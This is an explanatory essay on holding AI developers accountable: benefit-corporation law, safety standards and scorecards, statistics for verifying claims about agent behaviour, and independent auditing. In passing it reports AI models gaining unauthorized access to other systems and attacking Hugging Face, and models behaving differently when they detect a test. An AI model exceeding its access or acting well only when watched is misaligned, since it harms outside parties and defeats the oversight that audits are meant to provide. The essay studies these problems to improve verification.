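Stockholders can sue if the directors of a public benefit corporation fail to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Section 367 of the Delaware Code restricts these lawsuits to plaintiffs who own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

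At Anthropic, the second option makes an enormous difference. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. At that value:

- 2% of the company is worth $35 billion.
- $2 million is about 0.0001% of the company, or some 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price.

Before the listing, only a very large investor or a large coalition could have met the 2% threshold. Now a moderately wealthy individual can sue, as can a hundred people together with $20,000 of shares each. A campaign group could raise the money to buy enough shares, but the ordinary rules for suing on a company's behalf generally require plaintiffs to have owned shares when the company made the decision they object to.

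OpenAI isn't publicly traded, so the 2% rule still applies. According to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit's stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026. If that stake was still the 26% it received in the restructuring, the whole company was worth about $770 billion, and 2% of it about $15 billion. jeanne-s lists three holders well above the threshold: Microsoft (27%), the nonprofit (26%) and the Japanese investment company SoftBank (11%). Microsoft and SoftBank invested to make money, and the nonprofit can replace the directors without going to court. Employees hold about 25% between them, so a large enough group could also sue if they were willing to sue their own employer. OpenAI is reportedly planning to go public in 2027 or sooner, which would lower the threshold to $2 million.

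Winning a suit is harder than getting into court. As jeanne-s explains, a plaintiff would have to show either that the directors ignored one of the three interests almost completely or that they made a trade-off no rational person would make. A board that spends an hour on safety before it releases a risky model has probably done enough to defeat the first claim, and any plausible business reason could defeat the second. Customers and members of the public can't sue on these grounds.

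Section 367's ownership threshold probably doesn't apply to lawsuits over a missing statement to stockholders. The section limits lawsuits that enforce the duty to balance, which is in section 365, while the duty to provide the statement is in section 366. Read literally, the law could let someone with a single share ask a court to order the statement. This seems untested, and a company might argue that the statement is part of how it accounts for the balance. But that argument would be hard to fit to the wording, and a judge might have little sympathy for a trillion-dollar company that refused to provide a short statement.

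If that reading is right, Delaware stockholders can enforce the duty to report more easily than the duty to behave well. To challenge a false statement, though, a stockholder would first need evidence that it was false. With that evidence, an investor in a listed company could also sue for securities fraud, which has no 2% threshold but generally requires proof that the falsehood cost the investor money.

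### A constraint on directors, or a label?

People who think the PBC form matters usually point first to what it lets directors do. Gadinis cites *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a July 2026 decision by Delaware's Court of Chancery. The court held that directors of a traditional corporation must focus solely on stockholder wealth, while a PBC's directors "must balance stockholder pecuniary interests with the interests of other stakeholders". In an interview with Ortutay, Gadinis gives the example of Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. The offer so far exceeded the company's value that the directors had to accept it, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a PBC could have considered the effect on the public.

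That legal difference is real, but it mainly protects directors who already want to do the right thing. Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, stress that Delaware law lets a PBC's board choose profit over purpose, even if a nonprofit appointed the directors. They opposed OpenAI's restructuring (Whitmer runs LASST), so they had a reason to emphasize the form's weaknesses. Still, they seem to be right about the law, and the attorneys general evidently thought the form was not enough. The agreements require OpenAI's directors to put the mission first on safety, and Delaware law imposes no equivalent duty on Anthropic's directors.

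Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. The closest thing to such a test so far came in early 2026, when the Pentagon offered Anthropic and OpenAI similar contracts. Anthropic refused because it wanted protections against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed a contract that it says has stronger safeguards than the one Anthropic was negotiating. The Grunin Center concludes that the PBC form "did not function as a governance constraint in this case", since two PBCs faced much the same choice and made opposite decisions.

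This is decent evidence that the benefit-corporation form doesn't dictate an answer. A duty to balance interests was always unlikely to, since two boards can weigh the same interests honestly and disagree. The form may have helped Anthropic's directors refuse the money without worrying about their investors. That is uncertain, though, because the refusal turned out to be popular. Claude became the most downloaded AI app, and removals of ChatGPT from iPhones rose by 295%. The directors of an ordinary corporation could have defended the same decision as good for business.

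The benefit-corporation form gives conscientious directors some freedom, but outsiders can find out very little about how they use it. Gadinis, who is more optimistic about Anthropic than most critics, also considers monitoring the company's weakest point. Companies often hide their failures, and in scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew about the problems long before anyone else. A board's legal freedom to put safety first doesn't help with this unless outsiders can see what went wrong.

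### Developers outside the form

Of the eight AI developers the Future of Life Institute compares, only OpenAI and Anthropic are benefit corporations. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are ordinary for-profit companies, and Google DeepMind is part of one. xAI is no longer a benefit corporation, and SpaceX has since absorbed it.

A reporting duty that applies only to benefit corporations would therefore miss most of the companies that build these models, however dangerous the models are. Not For Private Gain notes that models from both Meta and Anthropic gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Benefit-corporation law would require Anthropic to consider such an incident in its next assessment of its effect on the public, but it would not require Meta to make an assessment.

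Imposing heavier duties only on benefit corporations would also give them a reason to drop that status. OpenAI would find this difficult because its nonprofit parent and two attorneys general are watching for changes to its charter. xAI had no such obstacles and dropped the status with only a charter amendment, which almost nobody noticed.

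## Against what standard could an AI developer's claims be checked?

Benefit-corporation laws require a third-party standard to be comprehensive, independent, credible and transparent, and no existing AI standard clearly meets all four requirements. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest on safety, but it lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Even a better standard wouldn't be enough, because many claims by developers are too vague to check until someone rewrites them.

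### Six candidates

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the EU's voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

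ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, both published in 2023, cover how organizations should manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the policies, roles and records a company uses to control its AI systems, and a company can pay an outside body to certify that it meets the standard. The NIST framework is voluntary guidance from the US standards agency, which doesn't certify organizations.

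Researchers have also produced scorecards. For the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. Finally, a developer could measure itself against its own safety framework.

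| Candidate | Comprehensive | Independent | Credible | Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Partly: detailed on severe risks, thin on workers and benefits | Probably: outside experts wrote it, but developers contributed | Yes: experts and a very wide consultation | Yes: free text, named authors |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Partly: covers how a company manages impacts, not how large they are | Unclear: industry experts help draft ISO standards | Yes: national standards bodies comment and vote | Partly: readers have to buy the text |
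| NIST framework | Mostly: considers harm to people, organizations and the environment, but sets no required results | Yes: a government agency wrote it | Yes: NIST consulted the public on drafts | Yes: free text |
| AI Safety Index | Partly: no domain for workers or the environment | Yes: a nonprofit outside the industry runs it | Partly: expert panel, no sign of a public comment period | No: reviewers choose their own weights |
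| Transparency Index | Mostly: includes data workers, energy and water, but only checks disclosure | Mostly: academics run it, though one has since joined Google | Partly: expert review, no sign of a public comment period | Yes: published indicators and scores |
| Developer's own framework | No: the company picks the risks | No: the company writes it | No: expertise, but no duty to consult | Partly: public text that the company can change |

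The statutes have no exception for a standard that only "partly" or "mostly" meets a requirement, so a strict court might reject every candidate in the table. A law for AI developers would probably need a revised test of whether a standard is comprehensive, because the statutory list of workers, customers, communities and the environment doesn't include the risk of losing control of a product.

### The EU Code's missing pass mark

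The Code is strongest on how to test a model. Developers must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reprints the text, includes detailed rules on test quality. Other researchers should be able to reproduce the results. Testers should get enough time, which means at least 20 business days for most tests, and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. These rules would make it harder for a developer to test a heavily protected version of a model and then release a less protected one.

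Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), each developer writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, then decides whether its model meets them. Because the Code sets no common pass mark, two developers could get identical test results, reach opposite decisions about release, and both comply. France's mission companies have the same weakness, because they write the objectives that their verifiers check.

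It is reasonable to let developers set their own thresholds, because nobody knows the right one for a risk such as loss of control, and a number that officials fixed in 2025 might already look wrong. Still, when a developer reports under the Code that a risk is "acceptable", readers should know that the developer defined the word.

Much of the Code's wording also needs interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is an entire report on one of the safety chapter's ten commitments, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It includes a detailed checklist for the measure that most needed clarifying. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of language-model tests for the German public sector, turns the Code's documentation requirements into a matrix for assessing models. These projects show that people can make the Code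 checkable, though the Commission's checklist covers a single measure and came out 15 months after the Code.

The Code's big advantage over the standards that benefit corporations use is that officials have approved it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, confirmed that the Code is adequate for its purpose. The page lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta, and adds that xAI signed only the safety chapter.

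The Code's independence from AI companies is more debatable. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen encouraging companies to sign the Code by telling them it was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". That description counts against a standard that is supposed to be independent of them. The Code probably still passes the Arkansas test, which limits how many seats industry holds on the governing body and how much funding it provides, but not its comments on drafts.

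The public may see little of the results. Developers give the EU's AI Office their full safety frameworks, but publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. They can also describe their own compliance, and Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI did so in July 2026. A company's own account of how it meets an outside standard closely resembles a benefit report.

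### What management standards and scorecards can show

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a company has a system for identifying and managing the effects of its AI, but it is little evidence that those effects are good, because a company can have excellent procedures and still build a dangerous model. The certificate would be most useful for checking claims that depend on careful records. The NIST framework is a sensible guide to what a company should think about, but it sets no test that a company could pass or fail.

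In July 2026, the AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. These grades are useful for comparing companies, but an outsider can't reproduce them, because each reviewer decides how to weigh the evidence and the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

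OpenAI came first in the index's risk assessment category because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with outside testers. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, and in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The reviewers may have been right, since a company can test more widely than its rivals and still miss something serious. But anyone who had treated the grade as an audit of OpenAI's controls would have been badly misled.

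The Transparency Index is much easier to reproduce because its indicators are specific and public. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. However, the scores measure disclosure, so a company that publishes alarming test results can earn the same point as one that publishes reassuring ones. The scores also partly measure effort, since the seven companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than the six whose information the researchers collected themselves.

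The average had been 58 in 2024. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed the indicators and made several of them harder. This makes the two averages hard to compare, a problem Murray also found in benefit reports. Still, some of the decline reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

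Klyman joined Google, one of the companies in the index, in October 2025. The paper discloses this and reports that the scores were final by then and that another author independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. Benefit corporations have to disclose similar ties to their standard-setters, and the paper's disclosure is a good example of how to do it.

### The developer's own framework

A developer's safety framework usually fits its models better than an outside standard does, because the people who wrote it know those models well. But the developer can weaken the framework when it is about to fall short of it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as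 a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

Some developers made their pledges depend on what competitors do. There is a case for this, since one company's pause might achieve little if the others carry on. But an auditor who checked a developer only against its current framework would report full compliance, even if the developer had deleted the relevant promise a week earlier.

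The auditor should therefore use the version that applied when the developer made its decision, and report any later changes. The EU Code helps because it requires a log of how and why a framework has changed. Developers can also start from an outside template, such as *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It draws mainly on the Code. A framework based on it would still be the developer's own, but readers could see where it departed from the template.

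### What happened to the White House commitments

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether the companies had kept these commitments.

To score the commitments, the researchers wrote 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used outside testers or limited access to its model weights. For each of the 16 companies, two researchers independently looked for evidence in what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The researchers attribute the disagreements mainly to uneven documentation and to ambiguous wording in the commitments, such as "advance privacy",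 which leaves it unclear what a company has to do.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, with an average of 53%. Companies scored especially badly on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The study's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, with 11 companies at zero, but its results section gives 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which has zero in the introduction and 100% in the table of scores. Both averages are low, and readers can find the inconsistency because the researchers published every score.

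A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the study gives no credit for anything unpublished and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. High scores can be misleading too. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that don't make such models passed automatically. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 84%.

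Wang and colleagues' main criticism is that nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments or tell the public about progress. Some companies published their own accounts, which weren't always convincing. Salesforce, for instance, took credit for paying people who find security flaws, but didn't specify that the program covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues recommend precise wording, commitments that suit each company's business, and public evidence, perhaps in a report six months later.

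Companies are still making voluntary commitments. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of ten new principles for responsible development, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Unless those principles come with criteria and a duty to report, someone will have to write a rubric for them as well.

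### Checking a claim about behavior

Suppose a developer says its coding agent deletes files without permission in under 1% of runs. Before anyone can test this, the developer has to specify the version of the agent, the kinds of tasks, the safeguards in place and what counts as permission. The auditor then has to decide how many runs are enough to test the claim.

If the true fault rate were exactly 1%, each run would have a 99% chance of being clean. The chance that *n* independent runs were all clean would be 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. By convention, 95% confidence means choosing *n* so that this chance is no more than 5%:

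0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The checker therefore needs 299 clean runs. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs approximates the highest fault rate that is still plausible, so a hundred clean runs support only a claim of "under 3%".

If the checker finds 8 faults in 1,000 runs, the result supports a claim that the true fault rate is under 1.5%. It doesn't show that the developer has met its target of under 1%, even though the observed rate is 0.8%, because an agent with a true rate of 1% would produce 8 or fewer faults about a third of the time.

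| Result | Observed fault rate | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 faults in 100 runs | 0% | 3.0% |
| 0 faults in 299 runs | 0% | 1.0% |
| 4 faults in 1,000 runs | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 8 faults in 1,000 runs | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 56 faults in 7,000 runs | 0.8% | Just under 1.0% |

Small tests are also unfair to good developers. An agent with a true fault rate of 0.5% easily satisfies the claim, but it would complete 299 runs without a fault only about 22% of the time. A checker who expects a few faults should plan for thousands of runs.

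The checker should also fix the plan in advance and report every run. If a developer with a true failure rate of 1% could repeat the 299-run test ten times, it would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one perfect result to publish. The runs also need to cover different tasks, since 300 attempts at one task provide little evidence about any other.

None of this shows that a 1% rate is safe. An agent that deletes files without permission in 1% of its runs would do so 10,000 times a day if it ran a million times a day.

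### Checking a claim about data

In September 2026, The New York Times reported that Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on user transcripts. The question came up because a discovery that Anthropic credited to Claude resembled unpublished work that biologists had shared with it.

Testing Claude can't confirm the statement. If Claude recited a long passage from someone's private conversation, that would be strong evidence against Anthropic, but failing to recite one would prove little, because models can't recite most of their training data. If Claude produced an idea similar to one in someone's private work, that wouldn't prove it was trained on that work, because it might have reached the same idea from public papers.

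A checker would have to look at records instead, and would first need Anthropic to settle what the statement covers:

- which versions of Claude, and which stages of their training
- which transcripts, including any from users who agreed to share them
- whether "trained on" includes material made from transcripts, such as summaries or artificial conversations
- which dates

The checker could then compare Anthropic's list of data sources with the logs of what each training run read. An unexplained gap between the totals would suggest that a source was missing from the list. The checker could also use ordinary accounts to have conversations containing unique phrases, and later search the training data for those phrases. This search would miss conversations that had been paraphrased, so the checker would still need the records of how Anthropic processed its data.

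The Transparency Index has useful indicators for this. They cover developers' five largest sources of usage data for training, how developers notify users, and whether a third party has direct access to the training data. Most developers disclose far less than this, and Wan and colleagues found that training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. But developers wouldn't have to publish private conversations or trade secrets, because a checker could inspect them in confidence and publish only the conclusion.

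### Checking a claim about spending

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, announced a $25 billion commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute, the commitment would initially cover "health and curing diseases" and "technical solutions to AI resilience". It equaled roughly a fifth of the foundation's stake in OpenAI, which was then worth about $130 billion.

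This ought to be the easiest of the three claims to check, because money has an agreed unit and accountants know how to trace it. But the announcement, as the institute summarizes it, includes no deadline, so the $25 billion could be spent at $5 billion a year over five years or $500 million a year over fifty.

The foundation would also have to decide what counts. It could count money when it promises a grant or only when it pays one. It might give away access to ChatGPT and value it at full retail price. "AI resilience" is broad enough to include safety research that OpenAI needed to do anyway. An auditor who had to settle these questions afterward would largely determine the result.

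With clear definitions, an auditor could examine bank records and grant agreements, and ask recipients what they received. Grants that recipients then spend on OpenAI's products should appear separately, because the money returns to the company. This is especially important because almost all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, as the *OpenAI Report Card* stresses.

Even a perfect audit would confirm only that the foundation spent the money. It could spend all $25 billion as promised and cure nothing.

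### When models recognize a test

Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test. This is a serious problem for the calculations above, which assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

Suppose an agent completes 300 runs without a fault but recognizes half of them as tests, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 150 runs are evidence about ordinary use, and they support a claim that the fault rate is under 2% rather than under 1%. If the agent recognizes every test, the runs provide no evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

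The EU Code tells developers to use the best available methods to reduce this risk. It treats a model that deliberately underperforms in a test as deceptive, and suggests that developers document how the test differs from real use. Testers could go further and report how often a model seemed to recognize the test, although a model might recognize a test without showing it.

A better way to check for common faults is to sample the model's real work after release, while protecting users' privacy. If the model behaves well because it treats every task as if it could be a test, users still benefit. But sampling works poorly for rare disasters, because developers need to know before release whether a model will help make a biological weapon. For those risks, developers have to rely on imperfect tests, and should claim only that the model passed them.

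### When results go out of date

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared eight developers' practices with the EU Code's rules on outside testing. It covered models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their developers have since replaced. Even if a year-old result for an old model is accurate, customers may learn little from it about the model they are using.

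A test also becomes less reliable once its questions get into a model's training data, because the model may do well from having seen the answers. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years is a long time in AI, but the Code mostly avoids becoming outdated between reviews by requiring up-to-date methods without naming particular tests. A standard for developers' reports could do the same, and also require each result to carry a date and a model version. A result should expire if the developer changes the model significantly.

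Frequent changes to the measures make it harder to follow a developer's progress. Murray suggests keeping a few measures for five years, which would help. It would also help to run the old and new versions of a test once on the same model, so readers can see how much of a change in the score comes from the test.

### Benefits have no common unit

Giving an AI developer a single score for its effects on society would require deciding how many lost jobs outweigh a faster cancer diagnosis, and the score's weightings would hide that judgment, as they did in B Lab's old points system. The Transparency Index sensibly avoids scoring these effects, and its indicator on benefits records only whether the developer has disclosed an assessment of them.

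An auditor can check the parts of a social-impact claim separately. Records can verify how much energy and water a developer used, how many people use its products and how much it gave away. Some benefits are measurable too. If a developer claims that its model helps doctors make fewer mistakes, researchers can randomly assign some doctors to use it and compare their error rate with that of the others. A lower rate would support the claim for those doctors and that task, but not for medicine in general.

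An auditor still couldn't certify that a developer "benefits all of humanity". The developer could publish that claim as its opinion, next to the facts that an auditor had checked. Developers might then replace some precise claims with grand ones, so a reporting rule would need to specify some facts that every developer must include.

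## Who would do the checking, and who would pay them?

Even if a rule specifies which facts an AI developer must report, someone outside the company still has to check them. A few nonprofits and government institutes already test AI models, but only when the developers give them access. There is good evidence that a company shouldn't choose or pay its own auditor. In an experiment in India, factories could no longer do either, and other inspectors re-checked the auditors' work. False reports of compliance with pollution limits fell by about 80%.

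### Testing by invitation

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the start of 2026, most outside testers could only send a model questions and read its answers, which is little more than an ordinary customer could do. A few got access before release, rarely for more than a few weeks and often for only days. Even then, a developer might change the model partway through the tests or strictly limit the number of questions.

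Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got deeper access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They found safety problems that the developers fixed before release. The UK institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior in AI models, had 15 to 20.

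Most testers worked under confidential contracts, which often restricted what they could publish. Some system cards didn't name the testers, so readers couldn't ask them what they had found. A developer could also refuse to take part. Testers who wanted access to the next model had a reason not to embarrass the developer.

Access has improved since then. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and the raw text in which those models reason before answering. The assessment covered one month. METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This assurance is useful because readers can't see what was removed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October,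 and tests of individual models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

The attack on Hugging Face strengthened the case for letting testers in earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. A developer may use a model internally long before selling it. The danger also depends on whether the company's monitors work, and a tester can't learn that by questioning the model.

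In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and a brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

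OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised two months earlier. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its pledge under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. They may fulfill that pledge and still fall short of Altman's promise, since the accord's pledge seems much looser.

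An evaluator with an employee's access can still learn very little by looking in the wrong places. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results of such access useful. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sensibly recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and publish what they find. It warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or developers ignore their findings.

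### A proposal to audit whole companies

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, wants to turn this patchwork into a profession. His nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), launched in January (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). *Frontier AI Auditing*, which he wrote with several dozen co-authors and published the same month, sets out the plan in detail.

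The auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims, and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, the security of models and data, and harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate audit of one product can mislead. The company may have a riskier model that only its staff use. It may loosen a filter after the audit, or protect its public service well while leaving the model's weights easy to steal.

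The proposal has four levels of assurance. The costs are loose estimates, and the last column gives the view in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
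| 2 | Months | Some internal workings of key systems, safety documents, past incidents and staff | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | All models, relevant staff and major decisions as they happen | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

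Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for all frontier developers and, in the near term, level 2 audits for the most advanced. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models among the first level 1 audits. METR's new access to Anthropic could support an audit close to level 2, depending on which documents and staff the team can reach.

Levels 1 and 2 mostly assume that the company is honest. In an April interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. A developer could similarly give auditors a safer model than the one it sells. At Level 2, auditors partly guard against this by comparing statistical signatures of the two models, but a determined company might find other ways to deceive them.

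Benefit-corporation laws don't require audits mainly because of the cost. Cost is a much smaller obstacle to auditing AI developers, because even a $1 million audit would be a trivial expense for the largest ones.

For a benefit report, the plan's main gap is social impact. It deliberately leaves out broad effects such as economic upheaval and the gradual loss of human skills, though Brundage and colleagues don't object to auditing them. It also doesn't cover a developer's charitable giving or water use. Checking claims about those would require accountants and environmental specialists as well as AI experts.

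Brundage and colleagues also want private organizations to do most of the auditing under government supervision. They argue that governments struggle to match the industry's salaries and keep up with new technology. Some have an interest in this conclusion, since three work at METR and two at Apollo Research. By their own figures, the British institute is also much larger than either organization. Still, a government that did all the auditing could favor friendly companies or punish hostile ones, so there is a reasonable case for using both government and private auditors.

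### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to hire auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollution. The factories chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the area, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

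In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 factories, and 240 of them kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
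- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

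| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that re-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and dust, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it.

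Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time. They reported more pollution at the factories that hadn't chosen them, where the client couldn't fire them and someone might check their work. This makes it unlikely that the experiment just attracted more honest firms.

The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The size of the effect is uncertain because capping a few extreme readings cuts it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

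The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Better audits helped because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

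Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Random assignment alone might have achieved little, since a factory could still have bribed its auditor if nobody re-checked the readings.

### What wouldn't carry over to AI

Gujarat had hundreds of factories and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. There are a handful of frontier developers, and few organizations could audit one. A random draw among three or four auditors might pick one that lacks the right expertise or employs the developer's former staff.

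Pollution is also much easier to measure than safety. Two teams can test the same wastewater and compare the numbers, which is how the researchers calculated the bonuses. Two AI auditors might reasonably disagree about whether a company's monitoring is good enough, and a bonus for agreeing with the second auditor could just lead the first to guess the second's opinion. Bonuses would work better for narrow tasks, such as reproducing a test score or tracing a payment.

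Auditors would also need longer to learn how an AI developer works. An auditor in Gujarat spent about three days a year at each factory, whereas a level 2 audit of an AI developer would take months. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in industries where auditors have to invest a lot in understanding each client. They acknowledge that auditors may guard their reputations more carefully in a market with few firms, but warn that recent American history gives little reason to rely on this.

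The experiment's main lesson still applies to AI. Auditors are more likely to report bad news if the client doesn't control their income and someone else might repeat their work.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

B Lab's certified companies and French mission companies pay the outsiders who verify them, and AI developers could easily end up doing the same. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, says evaluators should have full editorial control and developers shouldn't own them, give them other significant business or make any payment depend on their findings.

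These are good conditions, but a developer could meet all of them and still hire a more lenient evaluator next year, because a fixed fee protects only the auditor's pay for this year. Evaluators who charge nothing have a similar problem if they need the developer's permission to return.

Another common safeguard is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. An auditor would need at least ten clients to meet the 10% limit. The latest AI Safety Index graded only nine companies, so an auditor with no other work would exceed that limit even if it audited all of them. It could take on other clients, but the few people who can do this work would then spend less time on frontier developers.

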